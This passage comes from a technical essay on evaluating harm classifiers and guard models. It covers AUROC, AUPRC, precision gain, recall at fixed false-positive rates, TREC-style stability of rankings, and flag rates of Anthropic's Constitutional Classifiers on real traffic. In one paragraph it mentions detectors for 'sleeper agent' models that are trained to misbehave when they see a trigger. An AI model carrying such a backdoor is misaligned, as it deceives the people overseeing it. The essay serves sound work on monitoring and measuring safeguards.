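McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a benign item ranked immediately above a harmful one. The ten prompts contain two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and another at ranks 6 and 7. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 1/24, or 0.042, but average precision rises by 0.083 for the upper swap and 0.024 for the lower one. By their theorem, correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, while correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower-ranked one.

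The claim that AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking has exceptions. Moving the $k$-th harmful item up one place to rank $n$ raises average precision by $k/(n(n+1))$ divided by the number of harmful items. This gain is usually smaller further down the list, but it can grow when many benign items are ranked at the top. In a ranking of four benign items, two harmful, one benign and one harmful, swapping the last harmful item with the benign item above it raises average precision by 0.018, while doing the same for the first harmful item raises it by 0.017. A test set with many hard negatives could produce a ranking like this, but the claim holds for most rankings.

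McDermott and colleagues conclude that AUPRC is not generally superior under imbalance, and that the choice should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter. Imbalance can still affect that choice. If nearly all traffic is benign, even a 1% false-positive rate means many wrongly blocked prompts, so the operator has to set a high threshold, and only the top of the ranking matters. This is a good reason to distrust AUROC, but it supports any measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking, and AUPRC is only one of them.

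The cruder version remains popular. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that called AUPRC better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. They most often miscited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve but never said that its area was preferable. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, still gives the standard justification and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

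### Groups with different shares of harm

The extra weight AUPRC gives to mistakes among the highest-scoring prompts can also favour one group of users over another. Suppose 5% of the English prompts in a test set are harmful, but only 1% of the Welsh prompts are. The highest scores will mostly belong to English prompts, so correcting mistakes on English prompts will usually raise AUPRC most.

McDermott and colleagues prove an extreme form of this. They assume the scores are calibrated for the group with less harm, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm. As the prevalence of harm in that group approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable correction lies entirely within the other group approaches 1.

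They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing whichever change most improved the overall area. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally, while choosing by AUPRC favoured the 5% group. In a more realistic version, they chose among 15 random reshufflings of the ranking at each step, and choosing by AUPRC worsened the ranking within the 1% group.

The results were weaker on real data. On four datasets split by sex and by race, they were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905). A developer who selects guard models on a multilingual test set has reason to check each language separately, especially if most of the harmful prompts are in one language.

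### Trying to take prevalence out of the area

Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 items with prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same across prevalences, but its AUPRC changed drastically. They tried to correct AUPRC for prevalence by subtracting the area expected by chance, dividing by it, or rescaling so that a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, but none of these corrections worked.

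The two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8 show why. In each cell, the first number is for equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the second is for ten negatives per positive.

| Correction | Strong at the top | Weak at the top |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.23 |
| Subtract the chance area | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| Divide by the chance area | 1.7 → 5.6 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Rescale from chance to perfect | 0.67 → 0.46 | 0.49 → 0.15 |

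Subtracting the chance area makes one classifier look better on the imbalanced set and the other look worse. How much prevalence changes the area depends on the shape of the curve, which a single area doesn't record, so an exact correction requires the operating points.

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, changed the axes instead. They replace precision with

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}$$

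and transform recall in the same way. Chance precision then has a gain of 0 on every test set and perfect precision a gain of 1. Straight lines between points are also valid on the new plot, as they are on an ROC plot. The area also has a direct relation to an average F1 score on the gain scale. Flach and Kull consider this an important repair because F1 is a harmonic mean, whereas AUPRC takes an ordinary average of precisions.

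The change affects which model ranks first. In a comparison of 30 models on each of 886 tasks, the top model by AUPRC differed from the top model by the new area in 24% of tasks, and from the top model by AUROC in 29%.

Precision gain equals $1 - F/R$, where $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, so it doesn't depend on prevalence, but it shares the supposed fault of the ROC curve. The classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 has a precision gain of 0.99 at any prevalence, even at 0.1%, where most of its flags are wrong.

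Recall gain still depends on prevalence:

$$\text{recall gain} = 1 - \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-R}{R}$$

On a balanced set, the left half of the new plot covers recalls from 50% to 67%. At 1% prevalence, it covers recalls from 1% to 2%, so half the plot's width describes thresholds that miss at least 98% of harmful items. This makes the area under the curve a poor guide for rare harms.

### The usable end of the ROC curve

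AUROC has a similar problem, because it averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates above 5% make up 95% of that range, and hardly anyone would run a guard model that blocks more than one harmless prompt in twenty. Suppose guard A catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, then catches everything. Guard B catches 98% of harmful items with no false positives, and its ROC curve then runs straight to the top right corner. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but an operator who must keep the false-positive rate below 1% would catch nothing with A and at least 98% of harmful items with B.

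*PSA*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues on practical grounds for other measures. It responds to an Anthropic article on detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Most of the article's detectors had AUROCs of about 99%, which made them hard to tell apart. The post recommends reporting recall at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes.

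It takes the idea from research on privacy attacks that try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) rejected the false-positive rates of 3% to 40% common in earlier work as too high to be practically meaningful. One established attack identified no training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, an evaluator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags a chosen share of benign items, then measures the share of harmful items it flags. Karne (2026) did this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 10,000 harmless chats and a rate of 1%. On indirectly worded harmful requests, WildGuard had a higher AUROC than OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (0.96 versus 0.86), but at the 1% rate it flagged fewer of the requests (54% versus 59%).

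Matching false-positive rates also makes it fair to compare graded scores with yes-or-no verdicts, because the area for a yes-or-no verdict depends heavily on how the software joins the points. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared chatbots' own refusals with monitors that read the models' internal activations. It set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the chatbot refused. Monitors reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the chatbots refused 32%. Part of the gain arose because the keyword search used to identify refusals had counted some of them as answers.

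Recall at a very low false-positive rate can be unstable because, like precision recomputed for rare harms, it can depend on only a few benign items. A partial area under the ROC curve reduces this instability by averaging recall over false-positive rates from zero up to a limit. *LeakBoost* (2026), another study of privacy attacks, reports the partial area alongside recall at a fixed false-positive rate for this reason.

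Richardson and colleagues limited the false positive rate to 0.1 and showed that the partial area separates the two classifiers that AUROC rated equally. Up to that limit, average recall is 0.45 for the classifier that does better among the highest-scored items and 0.18 for the other. Neither figure changes with prevalence. A limit of 0.1 is customary in their part of biology but too high for most guard models. With a limit of 0.01, the evaluator would need many more benign items to get an equally stable estimate.

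Logarithmic axes make the same region visible because they give the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as much width as the range from 0.1 to 1. They can't show a false-positive rate of zero, and the lowest rate they can show depends on the number of benign items. The post recommends a logarithmic axis for recall too. That suits privacy attacks, which often succeed on very few people, but an ordinary recall axis is clearer for a guard model because a logarithmic one would push recalls of 0.90 and 0.99 almost together.

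### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, choose a measure based on the decision it is meant to inform. They ask whether there is a fixed quota of flags and whether the threshold is known in advance. If a review team reads exactly 500 flagged items a day, the relevant measure is precision among the 500 highest-scoring items. If the size of the quota is uncertain, AUROC and AUPRC are both reasonable.

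A system that decides separately whether to block each prompt has no quota. For such systems, Flores and colleagues recommend measures based on the costs of the two kinds of error, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. They also repeat the statistician David Hand's objection that, under AUROC, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the classifier's own scores. The measures they recommend need scores that can be used as probabilities, but guard models are often badly calibrated.

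McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are especially serious, because such a system would use a low threshold. This advice fits cancer screening better than harm classification. Missing a request for help with a weapon may do serious harm, but a service still can't block a tenth of its harmless traffic to catch it. Its operator needs to know the classifier's recall at the highest false-positive rate the service can tolerate.

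Other operators need to limit the share of flags that are wrong. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the precision-recall area and the ROC area for this purpose. A precision-recall curve gives the precision at each recall, but these operators have set a minimum precision and want the highest recall that meets it.

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
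| Compare rankings with no particular use in mind | AUROC |
| Compare rankings on one test set, with most weight on the top | AUPRC, with the prevalence stated |
| Block prompts automatically, with a limit on harmless prompts blocked | recall at that false-positive rate |
| Keep the share of wrong flags below a limit | recall at the required precision, for the expected prevalence |
| Fill a review queue of fixed size | precision among that many top-scoring items |

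### What the ROC curve still takes from the test set

AUROC is independent of prevalence only if any items added or removed are typical of their class, and the prevalence formula has the same requirement. Richardson and colleagues tested the effect of adding atypical items on a task from antibody research, using copies of the lowest-scoring negative. AUROC rose towards 1, and AUPRC did not change.

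The same happens with the ten prompts if we add 94 harmless requests that all score below the lowest-scoring harmful prompt, as the request to name a grey cat does. Prevalence falls to 4%, AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.99, and average precision stays at 0.75. Adding typical benign prompts would instead have lowered average precision and left AUROC about the same, as in the earlier table for 4% prevalence. A developer can therefore inflate AUROC by adding small talk to a test set.

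Harder negatives have the opposite effect, as Saito and Rehmsmeier's own data show. They tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. In the first test set, the negatives were real gene sequences with their letters shuffled. In the second, they were stretches of a worm's genome that another program had picked out as likely functional. These are the results for three of the programs.

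| Program | AUROC, shuffled negatives | AUROC, preselected negatives | AUPRC, shuffled negatives | AUPRC, preselected negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier present the very low areas in the last column as a success for precision-recall plots. Prevalence was also lower in the second set, 0.8% against 6.9%, which explains part of the fall in AUPRC. But the change in items, rather than in prevalence, caused MiRFinder's AUROC to fall by 0.22 and RNAmicro's to go from the lowest of the five to the highest.

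The choice of harmful items matters as much. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.70 on indirectly worded requests and 0.99 on blunt versions of the same requests, with the same benign chats for comparison.

Wrong labels also affect the ROC curve, particularly at its left edge. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for two versions of a safety probe, and warns that its supposedly benign datasets may contain a few unsafe items. At a rate of 0.01%, one unsafe item in every 10,000 could account for all the false positives.

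Label errors can even make AUROC depend on prevalence. If the labelling errors are random, the perfect classifier from the discussion of labels, measured against its imperfect labellers, has an AUROC of 0.95 on a balanced set and 0.82 at 1% prevalence.

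## Whether one classifier's lead over another survives a change of test set

Most published precision-recall curves are used to compare classifiers, and a comparison may be useful even if the scores mean nothing by themselves. A hard test set, or one with few harmful items, lowers every classifier's curve. The best defence of benchmark curves is that if the test set lowers them all about equally, the gap between two curves still reflects a difference between the classifiers.

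Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, answers critics of the Cranfield method by saying that it is meant to compare retrieval systems, and that its scores are relative, not absolute. Results are therefore comparable only within one collection, and even a subset counts as a different collection. Comparing a score from TREC 7 with one from TREC 8 is invalid. NIST's *Cranfield Tradition*, a slide from the same programme, adds that even people could not reach the theoretical maximum, since disagreement between assessors suggests a ceiling of about 65% precision at 65% recall.

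By these rules, nobody should compare Llama Guard's area of 0.945 on Meta's test set with its 0.626 on ToxicChat, but its lead of 0.04 over OpenAI's service on ToxicChat is a legitimate result. However, OpenAI's service led Llama Guard by 0.01 on OpenAI's test set, so a lead can also depend on the test set. Voorhees's evidence that leads are stable came mostly from changing the relevance judges, which hardly altered the order of systems but is an easier test than changing the topics or documents.

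### How much depends on the topic

Each system in a TREC test gets a separate score on each topic. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein, in *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data*, took the average precision of 42 runs on 50 topics and split the variation in those 2,100 scores into parts. Their model for run $i$ on topic $j$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is how much better or worse the run does in general, $b_j$ is how easy the topic is for everyone, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Topics accounted for 55% of the variation, runs for 18% and the remainder for 26%. In a second task, where systems matched new documents to standing requests, topics accounted for 71% and runs for only 9%.

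An easy topic raises every run's score, so the topic effect $b_j$ cancels when two runs search the same topics. The large topic share therefore doesn't quite support Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein's conclusion that different approaches work best on different topics. The remainder does not cancel, because it includes cases where one run does unusually well on a topic and another does unusually badly. It was larger than the runs' own share, which is why a comparison needs many topics.

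Given the size of the remainder, a lead of about 0.04 in mean average precision over 50 topics is more than chance would usually produce for one pair of runs picked in advance. If each run had searched its own 50 topics, differences between the topics would no longer cancel, and the lead would have to be about 0.07. Testing on the same items therefore reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

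The 42 runs form 861 pairs, and some will differ by more than 0.04 by chance. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein used a strict test that allows for this and required a lead of 0.158. It did not separate the top 20 runs, whose means ranged from 0.269 to 0.423. Other tests find more differences. Voorhees, in *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, reports that a t-test distinguished 52% of the pairs of TREC-3 runs and a randomisation test 79%, without correcting for the number of pairs. When two methods both found a difference, both always scored the same run higher.

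At least part of the remainder appears to be interaction, meaning that a run's advantage depends on the topic. In *Blind Men and Elephants*, Banks, Over and Zhang (1999) had only one score for each run on each topic, so they could test only for restricted patterns of interaction, but they found two that were statistically significant. The more flexible one accounted for about a sixth of the remainder, which is a lower bound on the true amount of interaction. They concluded that early hopes of definitive rankings had been too optimistic.

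Researchers have given very different answers about how many topics are enough. In *A few good topics*, Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009) quote advice from 1976 that fewer than 75 are of little use and 1,000 are sometimes needed, advice from 2000 that 50 are better than 25, and a 2008 estimate of 150. They also measured how many of the 50 TREC-8 topics were needed to reproduce the systems' full scores with a correlation of 0.95. A random choice needed 22 topics, the best possible choice 6 and the worst 41. They found those extremes by searching a huge number of combinations, so a random choice is unlikely to match them. But test builders seldom choose topics at random, and a deliberate choice could be much better or worse than average.

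### What happens on other collections

Changing the benign prompts in a harm classifier's test set is the closest equivalent to changing the documents in a retrieval test. In *Size and Source Matter*, Jones, Turpin and colleagues (2014) kept every relevant document in a TREC collection and varied only the irrelevant ones. For example, one version used only the irrelevant articles from the *Los Angeles Times*, and another used only those from the *Financial Times*. On each version, they compared all 120 pairs of 16 ranking formulas within one search engine.

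They then measured how often a statistically significant lead on one version was also significant, in the same direction, on another. The average for a version ranged from 8% to 74%, with a median of 62%. Agreement was higher when they drew the irrelevant documents at random instead of by source, so chance alone does not explain the result. They counted a lead as a disagreement whether it reversed or only shrank below significance, and the 16 formulas are closely related, with leads that were probably small. Even so, the versions ranked the formulas quite differently, with an average Kendall's tau of at most 0.67.

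Karen Sparck Jones met such a failure in research on keyword clustering, which groups words that often occur in the same documents so that a search for one word can also find documents containing the others. Sparck Jones (1988), in *A look back and a look forward*, recalls decent improvements on the Cranfield 2 collection once the groups excluded common words and joined only strongly connected ones. The same method helped less on other collections. Sparck Jones struggled through a long series of experiments to find out why, and after about ten years had nothing to show for the work on clustering.

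The same tests also established the technique of giving more weight to words that occur in few documents. It worked on collection after collection, and Robertson says it profoundly influenced later ranking methods. Nobody could have told from the Cranfield 2 results alone which of the two improvements would last.

### When one curve is above the other everywhere

One classifier dominates another when its ROC curve is on or above the other's everywhere. By a theorem of Davis and Goadrich, its precision-recall curve is then on or above the other's too, and this stays true if only the prevalence changes. At the same recall, both classifiers have the same number of true positives. The dominant one has no more false positives, so its precision is at least as high.

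Their theorem assumes a fixed number of harmful and benign items, but the argument works for any numbers. Prevalence does not change an ROC curve, so a classifier that dominates another on a balanced test set also dominates it at 1% or 0.01% prevalence. Its area under the precision-recall curve and its precision at any required recall are then at least as high as the other classifier's. Readers can check for dominance by comparing two published precision-recall curves from the same test set, even if they don't know the prevalence.

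The guarantee covers only changes in prevalence. New kinds of benign prompt can move the two ROC curves by different amounts, and then either classifier may come out ahead. On a small test set, one measured curve can also sit above another by chance, particularly at the left edge.

### When neither is ahead everywhere

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides data on what happens when neither classifier dominates the other. It combines seven public benchmarks, covering harms from jailbreaks to implicit hate speech. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and gave every model the same items. General-purpose models had to choose whether or not to flag each item, while guard models used their own output format.

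Averaged over the seven benchmarks, Google's general-purpose model Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27.2% of benign items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, also a general-purpose model, wrongly flagged 15.1% and missed 26.1%. Neither operating point is better on both kinds of error.

With recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and prevalence $\pi$, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is

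$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times R}{\text{precision} + R} = \frac{2R}{1 + R + F\,(1-\pi)/\pi}$$

Putting the two models' average rates into this formula gives their F1 for detecting harm at several prevalences. Only the 50% column corresponds to a mix that Hu tested. The other columns assume the rates stay the same as prevalence changes.

| Model | 50% harmful | 25% | 10% | 1% |
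|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Gemma leads on the balanced set, the two are level when about 25% of examples are harmful, and Qwen leads below that. When nearly everything is harmful, the false-positive term in the formula vanishes and the model with the higher recall leads. That term dominates when harm is rare, so the model with the higher $R/F$ leads, which is Qwen at 4.9 compared with Gemma's 3.4.

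The reversal is larger among the four guard models that Hu tested. Hu averaged their rates over six benchmarks, leaving out one about everyday moral judgements because the guards were never meant to handle those.

| Guard | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.891 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.833 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
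| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.498 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

The top two guards at 50% are the bottom two at 1%. WildGuard stays ahead of Aegis at both prevalences, as it must, because it has both the higher recall and the lower false-positive rate. (Both had trained on data that overlaps with one of the six benchmarks, which may flatter them.)

These reversals are between single operating points, not whole curves. Gemma's and Qwen's points could lie on the same ROC curve and differ only in default threshold. An operator facing 1% prevalence would raise Gemma's threshold before giving up on it. Hu released a score for every item, so anyone can draw the full curves and see whether they cross. Until someone does, the example is a reason for caution about tables of F1 at default settings, which many papers use to compare guards.

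Hu also compares models by their average penalty per item, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1, 5 or 10. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but raises few false alarms, has the lowest penalty when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, its penalty is 0.10. A system that flagged nothing would score 0.01, and it would also beat OLMo in the other four settings where OLMo ranks first. A model can therefore rank first at low prevalence just because the others do worse.

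### How stable the Safety-Flag order is

Hu, by contrast, reports that dropping any one of the seven benchmarks left the order of the five ranked models unchanged. The order also stayed the same in all 200 trials that used 100 random items from each benchmark, and in 92% of trials that used 50.

This is a weak test because the five models' scores are far apart. Hu ranks the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for benign items, and the scores range from 0.824 to 0.443, with gaps of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.20. The trials also reused items from the full set, and removing one benchmark leaves six sevenths of the data. Three stronger systems, Qwen2.5-32B and two from OpenAI, scored between 0.843 and 0.863, so their order would have been much easier to change, but Hu left them out of the ranking and therefore out of the stability checks.

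The method that Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein applied to TREC shows how much the spacing matters. Here benchmarks replace topics, and the score is accuracy, calculated from the error rates Hu gives for each model on each benchmark.

| Data | Due to system | Due to topic or benchmark | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-3, 42 runs | 18% | 55% | 26% |
| Safety-Flag, all five models | 66% | 13% | 21% |
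| Safety-Flag, best three models | 23% | 56% | 22% |

When all five models are included, most of the variation comes from the models, largely because Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items and does little better than chance. Among the best three, the benchmark accounts for more than twice as much of the variation as the model does, much as in TREC. People choosing a guard model are usually comparing a few good ones, so the bottom row is closer to their situation.

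The five models rank in the same order as on the full set on only two of the seven benchmarks, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. (ToxiChat is a set of Reddit-derived dialogues, unrelated to ToxicChat.) Gemma's lead is uneven across benchmarks, as the accuracies of the top two models show.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 84.5% | 70.5% | 14.0 |
| BeaverTails | 75.5% | 69.0% | 6.5 |
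| Aegis | 82.0% | 77.5% | 4.5 |
| ToxiGen | 82.5% | 80.0% | 2.5 |
| ToxiChat | 90.0% | 88.5% | 1.5 |
| WildGuard | 81.5% | 80.5% | 1.0 |
| XSTest | 83.0% | 89.5% | −6.5 |

Gemma's average lead shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.6 without Ethics, the benchmark of moral judgements that Hu considered unsuitable for comparing guards. The ranking stays the same, as Hu found, but it looks less secure than the word "unchanged" suggests. On XSTest, both models caught every harmful prompt and Qwen raised fewer false alarms, so Qwen leads there at any prevalence of harmful prompts.

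The wording of the instructions can also change which classifier leads. Hu repeated three of the benchmarks with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" exchanged. Gemma's miss rate on Ethics rose from 6% to 46%, and Qwen took the lead there by 2.5 points. On XSTest, Gemma took the lead from Qwen. A comparison of general-purpose models tests each model together with its prompt, and may not hold for the same models with another prompt. Guards with a fixed input format can be prompted in fewer ways, so this affects them less.

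### Whether a lead is larger than chance

Evaluators often compare classifiers by checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap, which loses the advantage of testing them on the same items. Hu measures how well each model's confidence ranks its own errors (lower scores are better) and reports intervals of 0.068 to 0.097 for Gemma and 0.079 to 0.116 for Qwen. The overlap does not settle whether the two models differ, because an unusually hard set of items would raise both scores together.

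A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two classifiers' areas under the precision-recall curve. The evaluator draws items from the test set at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each item keeps its scores from both classifiers, and the evaluator computes the difference between the two areas on the new sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance in the choice of items is an unlikely explanation for the lead. Drawing harmful and benign items separately keeps the prevalence of harmful items fixed.

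For recall at a set threshold, a simple formula estimates how many harmful items a comparison needs. Only items that one classifier catches and the other misses affect the difference. If the classifiers disagree on a share $q$ of the harmful items and the true lead is $d$, then an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

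| True lead in recall | Harmful items needed, 10% disagreement | Harmful items needed, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,900 | 15,700 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many items. A single benchmark in Safety-Flag has about 100 harmful items, enough to reliably detect only a lead of about 9 points or more, even if the two classifiers disagree on just 10% of those items. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample would need 200,000 labelled items to contain 2,000 harmful ones.

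The same formula applies to false positives. If one guard wrongly flags 0.2% of benign items and another 0.1%, and the two disagree on 0.2% of benign items, detecting the difference takes about 15,700 benign items. The gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, but at low prevalence and equal recall, the second guard would have nearly twice the precision.

All these calculations treat the items as independent draws from one source. They account for chance in which items were drawn, but not for the choice of source. For example, Gemma's overall accuracy is 3.2 points higher than Qwen's on about 1,400 items. Hu's rates imply that only one of the two models was right on at least 15% of the items. If the true figure is 20%, the interval for Gemma's lead runs from about 1 to 5.5 points, so Gemma is ahead on items like these.

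The answer is different if we treat the seven benchmarks as a sample of those someone might have used. Gemma's lead averages 3.4 points across the seven, but it varies so much that the 95% interval for the average runs from about −2 to 9. On this evidence, Qwen could easily be the better model on the average benchmark. More items from the same seven sources would narrow the first interval but barely change the second. To narrow the second, we would need more sources.

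An evaluator can account for this in the bootstrap by drawing whole groups of items, such as all the prompts written from one template, instead of single items. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, took the same approach in retrieval and estimated how often a different set of topics would reverse a conclusion. The error rates were higher than they had expected, especially with few topics. A comparison of two classifiers on three or four benchmarks has fewer groups than they would have recommended for any retrieval test.

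## What a curve can say about deployed traffic

The share of a classifier's flags that will be right in a product depends on its false-positive rate on the product's benign traffic, its recall on the harmful requests that matter there, and how common those requests are. A benchmark curve can provide the first two at best, and only if the benchmark's items resemble the traffic. An operator therefore can't infer that share from a classifier's lead over a rival, even if the lead is secure.

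The false-positive rate is the easiest of these to do without. Buckland and Gey's formula gives precision as recall times prevalence, divided by the flag rate. The flag rate equals the denominator of the prevalence formula, but an operator can measure it without labels by running the classifier on a day's traffic and counting the flags, even before letting it block anything.

Because precision can't exceed 1, the identity also means that recall can't exceed the flag rate divided by the prevalence. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests misses at least half of the harmful ones.

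Once a classifier is running, its precision is easy to measure directly by labelling a few hundred of its flags. Multiplying that precision by the flag rate gives the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged. Measuring how much harm the classifier missed is harder, because it requires searching the traffic it didn't flag.

### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its chatbot Claude against requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is a net 19 conversations, few enough that the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase also differs from the flag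 rate because it leaves out requests that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of the next-generation system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system scored real queries without affecting the replies, and it flagged 0.05% of the queries.

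That is 500 flags per million queries. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system's recall is 0.9. It then catches 90 of the 100 harmful queries in each million, so its precision is 90/500, or 18%. The assumed prevalence and recall are illustrative, and the precision depends heavily on the prevalence.

| Harmful queries per million | Caught, at a recall of 0.9 | Wrong flags | Precision |
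|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 499.1 | 0.002 |

A precision of 18% may be acceptable here because the classifier wrongly flags about one query in 2,400, and refusing a harmless question does little damage. The same precision would be too low if every flag closed somebody's account.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes both published figures as refusals of harmless queries. But Cunningham and colleagues define theirs, 0.05%, as the proportion of all queries refused, which includes any harmful ones. If every flagged query had been harmless, the system would have caught nothing and its precision would be zero. The 0.05% is still an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged, because it counts every flag, right or wrong.

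Anthropic also presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries. If a conversation had ten queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.5% of conversations would contain one. Flags probably cluster in fewer conversations than that, but the difference in units could still greatly change the size of the drop.

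For a closer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system of the older design on production traffic. It flagged 0.073% of queries, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. An intermediate design flagged fewer than either, at 0.038%. A low flag rate alone doesn't show that a classifier is good, because one that misses every harmful query can also have a low rate.

The same two comparison systems show how closely a false-positive rate on a benchmark matches the rate in a product. Cunningham and colleagues had set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude, but it did not reflect the nearly twofold difference between the systems. A test set full of hard negatives would have predicted either rate much less accurately.

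The choice of threshold can matter far more than the design. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because its developers prioritized robustness. An improved version for the same policy had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the prototype's precision would have been at most 0.023%, even with perfect recall.

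Anthropic later accepted a much higher rate for a more capable model. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the company as saying that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions would trigger a switch to a weaker model. This limit is a hundred times the 0.05% figure, but it applies to whole sessions and to safeguards that also cover cybersecurity. If 5% of sessions triggered the switch and one in 1,000 sessions was harmful, precision would be at most 2%.

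### Recall on the requests that matter

The recall of 0.9 in these examples is harder to replace with a measurement. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. An operator who mainly wants to stop the worst misuse would care more about the 94%.

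Both figures measure recall against another, stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that classifier missed. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 harmful conversations. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 60 and a quarter of the other 40, its true recall is 57%. Its true recall could also be higher than 78%, if it catches more than 78% of the other 40. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the methods miss different harms.

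Test sets can also understate recall. Developers often choose harmful items because earlier classifiers missed them, and ordinary misuse may be much easier to catch. The operator needs recall measured on a representative sample of the harmful requests that the product receives, perhaps with separate figures for the most serious kinds.

### How rare harmful or distressed use is

Companies seldom publish how much of their traffic is harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives related estimates of how often users show signs of distress or of depending too much on the chatbot.

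| Sign in the conversation | Share of messages | Share of users active in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

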